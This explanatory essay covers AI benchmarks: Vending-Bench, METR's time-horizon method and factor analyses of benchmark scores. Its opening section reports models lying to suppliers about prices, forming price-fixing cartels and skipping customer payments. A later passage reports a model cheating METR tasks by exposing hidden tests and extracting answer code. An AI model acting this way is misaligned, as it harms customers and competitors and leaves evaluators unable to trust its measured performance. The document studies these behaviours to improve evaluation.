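### Profits from lying and price-fixing

Some models have made money on Vending-Bench 2 by lying. Claude World reports that Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier it was a loyal customer that bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier, though it had been buying from competitors. The supplier cut its prices by 40%.

Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it paid $1.00 for each soda when it was paying $1.35. Its current supplier had refused to sell at $1.00, but the new one matched that price. In another run, the model multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's charges. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if there is evidence that the model had the true figure in front of it or invented the false one on purpose.

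Models have also tried to fix prices in Vending-Bench Arena, a version in which several models run vending machines at the same location and can email and trade with each other. Opus 4.6 persuaded three competitors to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. In a later game, described in a TechCrunch story that Reece (2026) quotes, the models were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 after the others agreed.

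TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could break the Sherman Act, an American competition law, and later made similar proposals anyway. It refunded customers a total of $8.54 over six games. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

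A bank balance doesn't show whether a model earned its money through deception or by choosing better products. If a model saves 35 cents on each of 1,000 sodas by inventing a quote, its score rises by $350, just as it would if the model had found a cheaper supplier. A more honest model may therefore rank lower even if it is the better manager. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives a possible example. Claude Opus 4.8 took part in fewer cartels than earlier models, and the company found none of their deceptive behaviour, but it also earned less. The models may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that honesty reduced its earnings.

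There is also good evidence that a model can do well without cheating. GPT-6 Astra has the highest balance in the table, and Andon Labs says it never lied. Breaking agreements didn't guarantee a win either. Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its competitors and GPT-5.6 Sol broke two, but TechFeed reports that Opus 5 finished their July contest with about $7,000, behind Sol's $7,400.

A model that misbehaves in a simulation might not do so in a real business. Andon Labs told a model to maximise its balance and said it would judge only that, so some of the bluffing may be like bluffing in a board game. Claude Fable 5 once reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". A real shop that cheated its customers would also risk bad reviews, lawsuits and prosecution, any of which could cost more than it gained.

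The obvious remedy is to add rules of conduct, as Suleyman did when he specified that the AI must make its million legally. But enforcing rules takes work. A Vending-Bench 2 run contains between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, and a person or another AI would have to read them and decide which statements were lies. The test would then lose part of its original appeal, because the score would no longer depend only on how much the AI earned.

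The choice of rule would also affect the ranking. Andon Labs could publish a record of each model's conduct next to its balance, or deduct dishonest profits where it can calculate them. If it instead disqualified every model it has caught lying to suppliers, GPT-6 Astra would keep first place, but GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and both Opus models would drop out of the ranking.

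## The case for measuring the length of tasks AI can complete

An AI's earnings depend on prices, competitors and luck as well as ability. METR instead measures tasks by how long they take people. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to AI agents (models that work through many steps with tools) and estimates each agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which its chance of success drops to half. An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time at tasks that take people two hours.

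*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure to compare models as far apart as GPT-2, from 2019, and o1, from 2024. An ordinary test suite can't do this, because questions that GPT-2 can sometimes answer are trivial for o1, and GPT-2 would score zero on anything that challenges o1. The time people take to complete tasks provides a scale that covers both models, because it ranges from a few seconds to days.

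The Epoch Capabilities Index can also put weak and strong models on the same scale, but its units are arbitrary. A score of 150 means nothing to someone who doesn't know the index, whereas most people have some idea of what a programmer can do in two hours.

METR also argues that the results have followed a steady trend. Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months (212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249). If GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds, the horizon doubled nearly eleven times in six years to reach one hour. A forecaster can use a trend like this even if each model's horizon is uncertain.

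This approach depends on human time being a good guide to how difficult a task is for AI. It was a good guide on METR's tasks, where the logarithm of the human time explained about 83% of the variation in models' average success rates. Long tasks also give an agent more opportunities to go wrong, so they test whether it can recover. Kwa and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4 had repeated an action that wasn't working in 12 of 31 failed runs, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. But o1 gave up too early in half of its failed runs, compared with about a quarter for GPT-4, perhaps because the tasks it failed were harder.

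### From people's times to a model's horizon

The original suite had 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST, a collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, supplied 97 tasks that take people between a minute and about 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems, each meant to take an expert eight hours. METR wrote the other 66, which take people between one and 30 seconds, because the oldest models failed at everything longer than a minute.

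| Human time | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing share trades about 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics processor |

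A program scores every task automatically, and METR keeps most of the tasks private.

To time the HCAST tasks, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents, with their screens recorded to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR used 286 successful attempts out of about 460. If several people completed a task, its length is the geometric mean of their times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks that had no usable human time.

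In RE-Bench, people can keep improving their solutions for as long as they have time, so METR counts each task as eight hours long. An agent succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

Each agent then attempted every task about eight times (METR now uses six attempts), with the same tools as the people. Each run counts as a success or a failure, even on tasks that allow partial scores. Some tasks are near copies of each other, such as making crosswords of different sizes. METR groups these into families and gives tasks in larger families less weight. Each task in a family of four counts half as much as a task with no near copies.

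The last step is to fit a curve to each model's results. The probability of success is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where t is the time the task takes people, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A program searches for the values of h and β that best fit the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is 50%.

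This has the same form as the ECI formula, with log₂ h as the model's ability and log₂ t as the task's difficulty. Epoch AI infers difficulty from how well models do, while METR measures it by timing people on the tasks, so METR's scale can be read in hours.

### A worked example: GPT-5

METR originally estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 137 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) on the forum LessWrong. These two points are enough to recover the slope of the curve relating success rate to task length.

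A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so β × log₂(137/25) must equal ln 4, or 1.386. Since log₂(137/25) is about 2.45,

β = 1.386 / 2.45 ≈ 0.565.

Each time a task's length doubles, GPT-5's odds of success are multiplied by exp(−0.565), or about 0.57. The odds are even for a 137-minute task and 0.57 to 1 for a 274-minute task, which is a 36% chance of success.

The same formula gives GPT-5's chances on tasks of any length. A 10-minute task is about 3.78 doublings shorter than 137 minutes, so

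P = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.565 × 3.78)) ≈ 89%.

An eight-hour task is about 1.81 doublings longer, so

P = 1 / (1 + exp(0.565 × 1.81)) ≈ 26%.

GPT-5 could complete some tasks that take a person a full working day, but it failed about one in ten tasks that take ten minutes.

These are averages over many tasks, and GPT-5's chances on a particular task could be very different. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who regularly used it for one kind of work might have found it much more or much less reliable than a 50% horizon suggests.

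The curve is also least trustworthy at its ends. Extending it to 99% success gives GPT-5 a horizon of about half a minute, but METR doesn't publish horizons at that level. In a note published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa, a lead author on the original paper, explains that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, and almost none of the tasks could be faulty. If errors made 2% of them impossible, even a perfect model would succeed on only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero.

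The 80% horizon is not fully independent of the 50% horizon, because both come from the same fitted curve, which has two adjustable numbers. If a new model matched GPT-5 on short tasks and beat it on very long ones, its curve would be flatter, and its 80% horizon could be shorter than GPT-5's even though it was no worse at any task.

### Common misreadings

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. The most common mistake is to think it means an AI can work on its own for two hours. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people, partly because they write code in one go and need to look up less.

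A model also cannot get a long horizon by doing a short task many times. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task in METR's sense is one whose parts depend on each other, such as debugging a complicated system where each repair reveals another fault.

A 50% horizon is also a poor guide to what someone can safely delegate. Kwa points out that some tasks are only worth automating if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially where mistakes are serious or hard to spot. He adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over. A better agent may need help half as often, but its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

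An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do a day's work in any job, a reading METR rejects on its results page. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer visually. Many jobs also involve dealing with other people, and a program can't score success in them.

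METR times people who are new to each task, like a recent hire or a freelancer, so even in programming its hours are not those of an experienced employee. When Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with METR's own staff on a small set of real problems in METR's software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. AI agents did about as well as their time horizons predicted when problem length was measured by the contractors' time, but worse than predicted when it was measured by the maintainers' time. A task that matches an agent's two-hour horizon might therefore take someone who knows the code only 7 to 24 minutes.

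### From one hour to sixteen

In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of just under an hour, though Kwa and colleagues' abstract gives it as around 50 minutes. The table shows how METR's estimates changed after that.

| Model | Estimate from | Task suite | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | Original | 56 minutes | 28 to 94 minutes |
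| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Original | 2.3 hours | 1.1 to 4.7 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | Original | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 1.1 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 1.1 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 1.1 | 16 hours or more | – |

The intervals are so wide that small differences between models mean little. Kwa writes that he has no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5. He is more confident in the trend, because most of the error affects all the models together. If METR happened to pick two-hour tasks that are unusually easy for AI, it will overestimate every model's horizon, but the ratios between newer and older models' horizons will still be about right.

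Estimates for the best models were uncertain mainly because there were too few long tasks. Finding the task length at which a model fails half the time requires many tasks that the model often fails. The original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. The essay *How to game the METR plot* adds that only six tasks took between two and four hours, and most of those came from cybersecurity contests. In that range, a model's result could depend heavily on whether its developer had trained it on such contests.

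METR released version 1.1 of the suite in January 2026. The update added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, some of which had confusing instructions or were too easy to cheat on. That brought the total to 228, including 31 tasks of eight hours or more. However, METR had human completion times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others.

The new suite changed some results considerably. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Lower horizons for older models and higher ones for newer models made progress look faster, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, and acknowledges that it had no strict rule for deciding which tasks to include. A claim that progress has sped up, at least if it rests on a difference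 of this size, is therefore less secure than the claim that horizons have been growing exponentially.

Within months, version 1.1 was also too easy for the best models. Cotra described the suite as nearly saturated in March, when the upper limit of the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than twelve times the lower limit. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the result for that model is best read as a minimum.

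Cheating made strong models even harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR found that the model's measured horizon depended heavily on how these runs were detected and treated. Counting a successful cheat as a success gives a longer horizon than counting it as a failure, and an undetected cheat also lengthens the horizon.

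### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update on 20 November 2026. Faisal reports that it adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Citing The Information, Faisal also reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that would take a person about one working week. If that means 40 hours, the horizon of the best models has more than tripled since Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different suites.

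Faisal uses the same source and gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold under the original seven-month trend. The new mix of tasks may explain some of the difference, as it did in January, but probably not a rate almost twice as fast.

The update also covers work that the horizon method can't handle. Every task in the earlier suites needed a result that a program could check. Developers can use such tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets a reward when it succeeds, and this has produced large gains in coding and mathematics. Reinforcement learning is much harder when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. A researcher who chooses a new direction, for instance, may not find out for months whether it was a good choice. AI research, METR's main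 concern, involves many such choices.

Models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of a report by MIT Technology Review. In one judgment task, models had to design new tests of AI, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

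On the test-design task, METR's staff did not consider any of the models' designs useful. Yet METR rates newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", while it rated models a year earlier "clearly below the bar". These two findings are hard to reconcile as Newsroom America presents them. Perhaps the best designs were nearly good enough but still needed reworking before anyone at METR would use them. Either way, the models have improved at this task, so the update doesn't show that coding has advanced without any improvement in judgment.

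METR can't yet tell whether judgment is improving as fast as the time horizon. It has only a few grades on one task, which is too few to show a trend, and graders have to read each design and form an opinion of it. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

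METR had been moving in this direction before November. Its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR (2026)) used five tasks, including a set of conceptual arguments that people had already rated and a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. When METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, it relied mainly on that contest and on information from Anthropic. This is a sensible way to assess a model that is too capable for the suite to measure, but a result on one contest can't be converted into hours, so this approach loses the common unit that was METR's original reason for measuring time.

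### Criticisms and METR's replies

The essay *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are unrealistic, that the human times are of poor quality and that the suite concentrates on software. METR's researchers have also discussed these issues publicly. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a co-author of the original paper, covers what task length means, why METR focuses on software and why it uses length to measure difficulty. Kwa's note, from the same month, mostly lists the method's limits.

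Kwa and colleagues had tested the realism objection in the original paper. They listed 16 ways in which real work tends to be messier than a benchmark. For example, a task might be new to everyone, have a limited budget, or require people to coordinate in real time. They then gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task one point for each of the 16 that applied. The tasks averaged 3.2 points and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

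Messier tasks were harder for the agents than their length alone would predict, with each extra point of messiness reducing the average success rate by roughly 8%. But on tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and tidier halves of the suite. METR concludes that messiness shortens horizons without slowing their growth. That is reasonable for tasks with up to 8 points, but METR had no data on messier work, such as research papers.

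Later evidence has strengthened the objection. METR reports on its results page that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests. Code that passes every test can still be unusable, for example because it lacks documentation. Kwa also argues that developers can train on any task a program can grade, a problem METR can't easily fix. To avoid overstating what models can do in practice, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the developers' own. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real research are far shorter than METR's trend implies.

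Length may not be the right measure of difficulty for other kinds of work. Kwa mentions SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software jobs that OpenAI scored by their price. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, yet OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate. Kwa doesn't know why. Success rates didn't fall as projects got longer on the Remote Labor Index either. If success doesn't fall with length, METR's curve is flat and gives no meaningful time horizon. The strong link between length and difficulty on METR's own tasks may be partly due to its choice of tasks, which range from three-second questions to eight-hour programming projects. The other two benchmarks have a narrower range of lengths and a wider range of work, or at least of prices, and both differences would hide the effect of length.

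The criticism of the human times is easier to test. METR treats each task's length as exact, although it may come from one or two people or from a researcher's estimate. METR also ignores failed attempts. If someone gives up on a task after ten hours, that suggests the task takes longer than ten hours, but it doesn't affect METR's figure. Kwa says METR leaves failures out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. He agrees that counting them would increase the estimated task lengths, but says that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people METR hired.

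*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates how much these problems matter. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals around models' horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's testers were, as a group, faster or slower than typical by as much as they differ from one another, the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

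The doubling time is stable because it depends on ratios. If every human time in the suite were twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon would double too, but the doubling time would not change. An error that grows with task length is more serious. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. In that case, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, METR would underestimate the best models' horizons, and progress would be faster than its graph shows.

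Estimated times could cause errors in either direction. Kwa reports that his colleague Tom Cunningham warned that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. Timing more people would help, but *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing each of fifty 32-hour tasks twice could easily cost over a million dollars.

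Errors in the human times would leave the basic finding intact. Kwa and colleagues' tasks range from about a second to 30 hours, and no plausible mistake about how long people take could produce growth from seconds to hours. The finding also held when they left out the very short tasks, which METR's critics might suspect of distorting the trend. The longer tasks alone, with models from 2023 to 2025, gave a doubling time of 191 days, close to the 212 days for the whole period. The errors do affect any claim that a particular model has reached a particular number of hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also shows that equal multiples of human time do not correspond to equal increases in difficulty for AI.

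METR largely accepts that its suite is about software. It has found that time horizons are also growing exponentially in several other fields, but the horizons themselves are very different. Using software tasks suits METR's focus on AI research, but it also favours the models. Kwa and colleagues explain that most HCAST tasks need no visual skills because current systems are better with text, and an agent can solve every HCAST task by typing commands. A suite that represented human work in general would include many tasks that are harder for agents.

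The most important objection to using time horizons to judge general intelligence is that they measure only the length of tasks a model can complete in a few related fields. A system could reach a horizon of several months in software and still be unable to follow a film or settle a dispute. To support a claim of generality, a tester would need horizons for many kinds of work and would need to pay particular attention to the shortest. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

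The scale also has no obvious point at which general intelligence begins. Kwa thinks there is a good argument that an AGI would have an infinite horizon. If a system can do everything people can do, its success rate should never drop below half just because a task takes people longer. But no test suite can confirm an infinite horizon, because every suite has a longest task.

Very long horizons are also hard to define, because nearly all projects that last for months involve other people, who give feedback, change their minds and take over parts of the work. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI can replace someone on a three-year project if a manager gives it as much feedback as a person would get, or that it can do the whole job with no help. METR had no tasks at the time in which an agent works with a person over several exchanges, so he concluded that the question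 had no right answer.

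## Whether the different tests measure one general ability

A long time horizon in software would be good evidence of general intelligence if the same ability also helped models succeed at mathematics, design and running a shop. The choice of benchmark would then matter little, because any sound test would rank models in about the same order, and developers could use the cheapest. If models instead have many separate abilities, a model can lead on one benchmark and still lack an ability that another benchmark tests.

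Psychologists have argued about whether mental tests measure one general ability since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one test tend to do well on others, even quite different ones. He proposed that a single general intelligence, *g*, was the cause. Researchers now run this kind of analysis on language models, using benchmark scores instead of mental test scores.

### How to extract a general factor

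Suppose five models take three tests and get these scores:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| C | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| D | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| E | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.7, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Principal component analysis, a standard method, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If k tests all have the same correlation r with each other, this sum (the first component) captures a share of

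(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

In the example, that share is (1 + 2 × 0.7) / 3 = 80%. With three unrelated tests it would be 33%, no more than one test captures alone. Factor analysis is similar but excludes the variation specific to each test. With either method, researchers speak of a general factor when one dimension dominates and every test has a positive weight on it.

Much of the 80% comes from models D and E, which beat the others on every test. Models A, B and C all average 20, but each is the best of the three on a different test. Among these three, every correlation between tests is −0.5 and the general factor disappears. A buyer could use any of the tests to choose D over A, but would need the test that matches the job to choose between A, B and C.

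Even a large general factor doesn't prove that there is one underlying ability. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, recalls an objection that Godfrey Thomson raised in 1916. Suppose each test draws on a random half of a large pool of unrelated skills. Any two tests will share about half of their skills, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. With ten such tests, the first principal component explains (1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10 = 55% of the variance. In people, the figure is typically between 40% and 60%, so overlapping skills alone could produce a factor of that size.

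### The general factor in language models

Language models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so the category makes only a modest difference.

Several studies have looked for a general factor in benchmark scores, including Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). Ryan Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* used tasks such as recommending films and tracking shuffled objects. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) covers recent frontier models and includes economic benchmarks, while *AGC-Bench* (2026) tests creative work such as storytelling. Epoch AI's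 *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses a wide mix of benchmarks that includes computer use and video.

| Study | Data | Share of variation on the main factor |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023 | about 50% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 benchmarks | about 66% |
| Kearns | 19 tasks from one leaderboard | 72% of the variation that the factors explain |
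| *One Capability or Many?* | 12 benchmarks | 79.4% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 models, six creative domains | 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, five benchmarks | 90% |

The methods differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but most are higher than the usual figure for people. This may only mean that language models differ more in overall strength than people do, as D and E differ from the rest in the example. A higher percentage doesn't make models more generally intelligent than people.

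Part of that difference comes from progress over time. GPT-2 XL scores lower than Claude Opus 4.5 on almost any test, so including both raises the correlations between tests. Krakauer adjusted for this by comparing each model with the score its release date would predict. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, which is still large. Model size also explains some of the agreement. When Kearns adjusted for each model's parameter count, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

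Kearns also built a model of the scores that accounts for size and for the S-shaped rise of scores with ability. In this model, the dominant factor split into two, which accounted for 41% and 36% of the explained variation. Kearns credits the improvement to separating size from ability, but the factor split in nearly the same way in a version that allowed only for the S-shape. The number of factors a study finds can therefore depend on a technical choice about the scale of the scores. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), another early study, found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

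Krakauer argues that the general factor has already peaked. On five benchmarks, its share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% for those released in the following six months. Each figure comes from only seven models. The range of scores may also have narrowed as models approached the maximum scores, which would lower the share even if the underlying abilities had not changed, as removing D and E does in the example.

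Krakauer then subtracts the general component from the scores and finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. With five tests, the subtraction alone would produce an average of about −1/4. The benchmarks have nearly equal weights, so what remains of each model's scores adds up to about zero, and a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on another. The negative correlations are therefore little evidence for Krakauer's interpretation that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. The correlations that remain positive are more informative. They are between competition mathematics and graduate-level science (0.59), and between simple arithmetic problems and short coding tasks (0.53). This suggests a division between difficult reasoning and routine execution, although Krakauer's significance test did not confirm a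 second factor.

Epoch AI found a second component that is borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at operating computers and other agent tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models, while the five lowest were all OpenAI's. The pattern matches Anthropic's focus on coding agents, so it probably reflects a company's priorities rather than a natural division between mental abilities.

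### One ability, or many that developers improve together

Epoch AI describes two situations that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" one, a single ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, and the only way to improve a model is to raise that ability. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each separately. A developer with enough money can raise every score in either case.

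The difference matters for tasks that nobody has trained a model to do. In the deep case, models that score higher on existing benchmarks should also do better on new tasks. In the contingent case, somebody has to pay for each improvement. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent case, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Heavy spending on training data for particular industries is further evidence, though developers might spend this way even if the training carried over well to other work.

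Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark of something unusual that developers haven't trained for, then checking whether scores on it follow the general component. This is hard because outsiders rarely know what a model saw in training.

### Abilities that the factor can't show

A general factor describes the differences between models. The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers, points out that the analysis therefore can't detect an ability that every model has or every model lacks. Suppose the five models in the example take a fourth test, on remembering a conversation from last week, and all score zero. The test adds no variation to explain, so the general factor still accounts for 80% of the variation, and the result doesn't show that all five models lack this ability. *A Definition of AGI* reports a real case in which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories.

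Studies disagree about whether there are one, two or three factors behind models' benchmark scores. The ADeLe Team thinks this is because the studies use narrow sets of benchmarks and the models they compare change every few months. Psychology has less of this problem, because human abilities change little from one generation to the next and psychologists spent decades broadening their tests.

The team's own method rates how much each question requires of 18 abilities, such as attention, reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences. It then compares these demands with a model's profile, which is its level on each ability, to predict which questions the model will answer correctly. When one question that GPT-4o got right was paired with one it got wrong, both from tasks the method was not trained on, the method rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly about 85% of the time.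 Guessing would give 50%. The published results stop at models like o1, from 2024. Good predictions also don't prove that the 18 abilities are separate. But a profile can show a weakness that all models share, which a factor analysis can't.

Models can also match people's overall results and still find different things difficult. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, confirmed a general factor in 156 models, then gave ten models and 11 people a search task used in psychology. The test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can't contain one. People's errors came mostly from forgetting where they had looked. They scored about 0.9 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 with a record of their past moves. Models always had this record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder version with images. Adding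 a text description that contained no new information raised one of GPT-5's scores from 0.63 to 0.99. The human sample is small, but the models clearly had a different problem from the people, which was using information they already had in front of them.

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls systems "jagged" when they do expert work but fail at things most people find simple. Jaggedness is compatible with a large general factor. If every new model improves at everything but starts from the same uneven profile, the correlations between test scores will be high and the unevenness will remain.

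### Task length in other fields

Time horizons also depend on human time predicting difficulty for AI, which METR had shown mainly for software.

In July 2025, METR applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. For science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer visually were much shorter, about two years behind, but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's driver-assistance software, measured by how long the car drove before a person took over, improved more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. Thomas Kwa of METR later put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

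Growth was exponential or slightly faster in every field that METR could measure this way, but the data are rough. Kwa estimated how long mathematics problems take by timing himself on 28 of them, and the times for programming problems came from a rule of thumb of 8, 20 or 40 minutes. When METR had only an overall score for a benchmark, it assumed that success rates fall with task length as steeply as they do in its own suite. The results for those benchmarks can't be evidence that length predicts difficulty, because METR assumed this to calculate them.

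Video is a clear exception. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that slow decline continued, its success rate would reach 50% only for videos of more than 1,000 minutes. A question about a long film may need no more steps than one about a short clip, and people can skip through a film, so video length is also a poor guide to how long a person would need to answer. METR left video out of its main analysis, so its finding of similar trends covers only the fields where length is a useful measure of difficulty.

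*WeirdML Time Horizons* supports METR's growth rate with a different set of tasks. It gives a doubling time of 4.8 months, with horizons rising from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. However, four AI models estimated how long a typical researcher would need for the tasks, and nobody timed people to check. The models' estimates sometimes differed more than tenfold. For three tasks, the benchmark's creator gave estimates three to eight times lower. Adjusting for this shortens the horizons by a similar factor but only raises the doubling time to 5.7 months. All the tasks involve machine learning, so they provide a second measurement in a field close to METR's own.

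Even within one field, tasks that take a person equally long may not be equally hard for an AI. In that analysis, GPT-5 had a shorter time horizon when success required a very high score than when a modest one was enough. The analysis suggests that a task needing one brilliant idea might take a person as long as a task needing a lot of routine code, but that an AI would find the routine code much easier.

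### Rising tides

The largest test of task length outside software comes from the research group MIT FutureTech. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) started with a US government list of job tasks and kept those that, by GPT-4's estimate, a language model could speed up by at least 10%. They wrote about 12,000 examples of more than 6,000 tasks and gave each example to five of 41 models. Workers with relevant experience made over 60,000 evaluations of the results on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 means that a manager would accept the work without edits.

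The workers rated 60% of the responses at least 7, and rated 27% of them better than an average worker's. Longer tasks were only slightly harder. If the success rate is 60% for tasks of one length, the predicted rate for tasks that take people ten times as long is about 53%. It would be 34% with the slope that Mertens and colleagues calculate from METR's data.

If success rates fall steeply as tasks get longer, models quickly go from nearly always failing at tasks of a given length to nearly always succeeding. A gradual decline means that models improve on short and long tasks together, which is what Mertens and colleagues found. Models from 2025 improved on those from 2023 and 2024 by about the same amount at every task length, and also across most kinds of job. If the trend continues, the researchers expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030.

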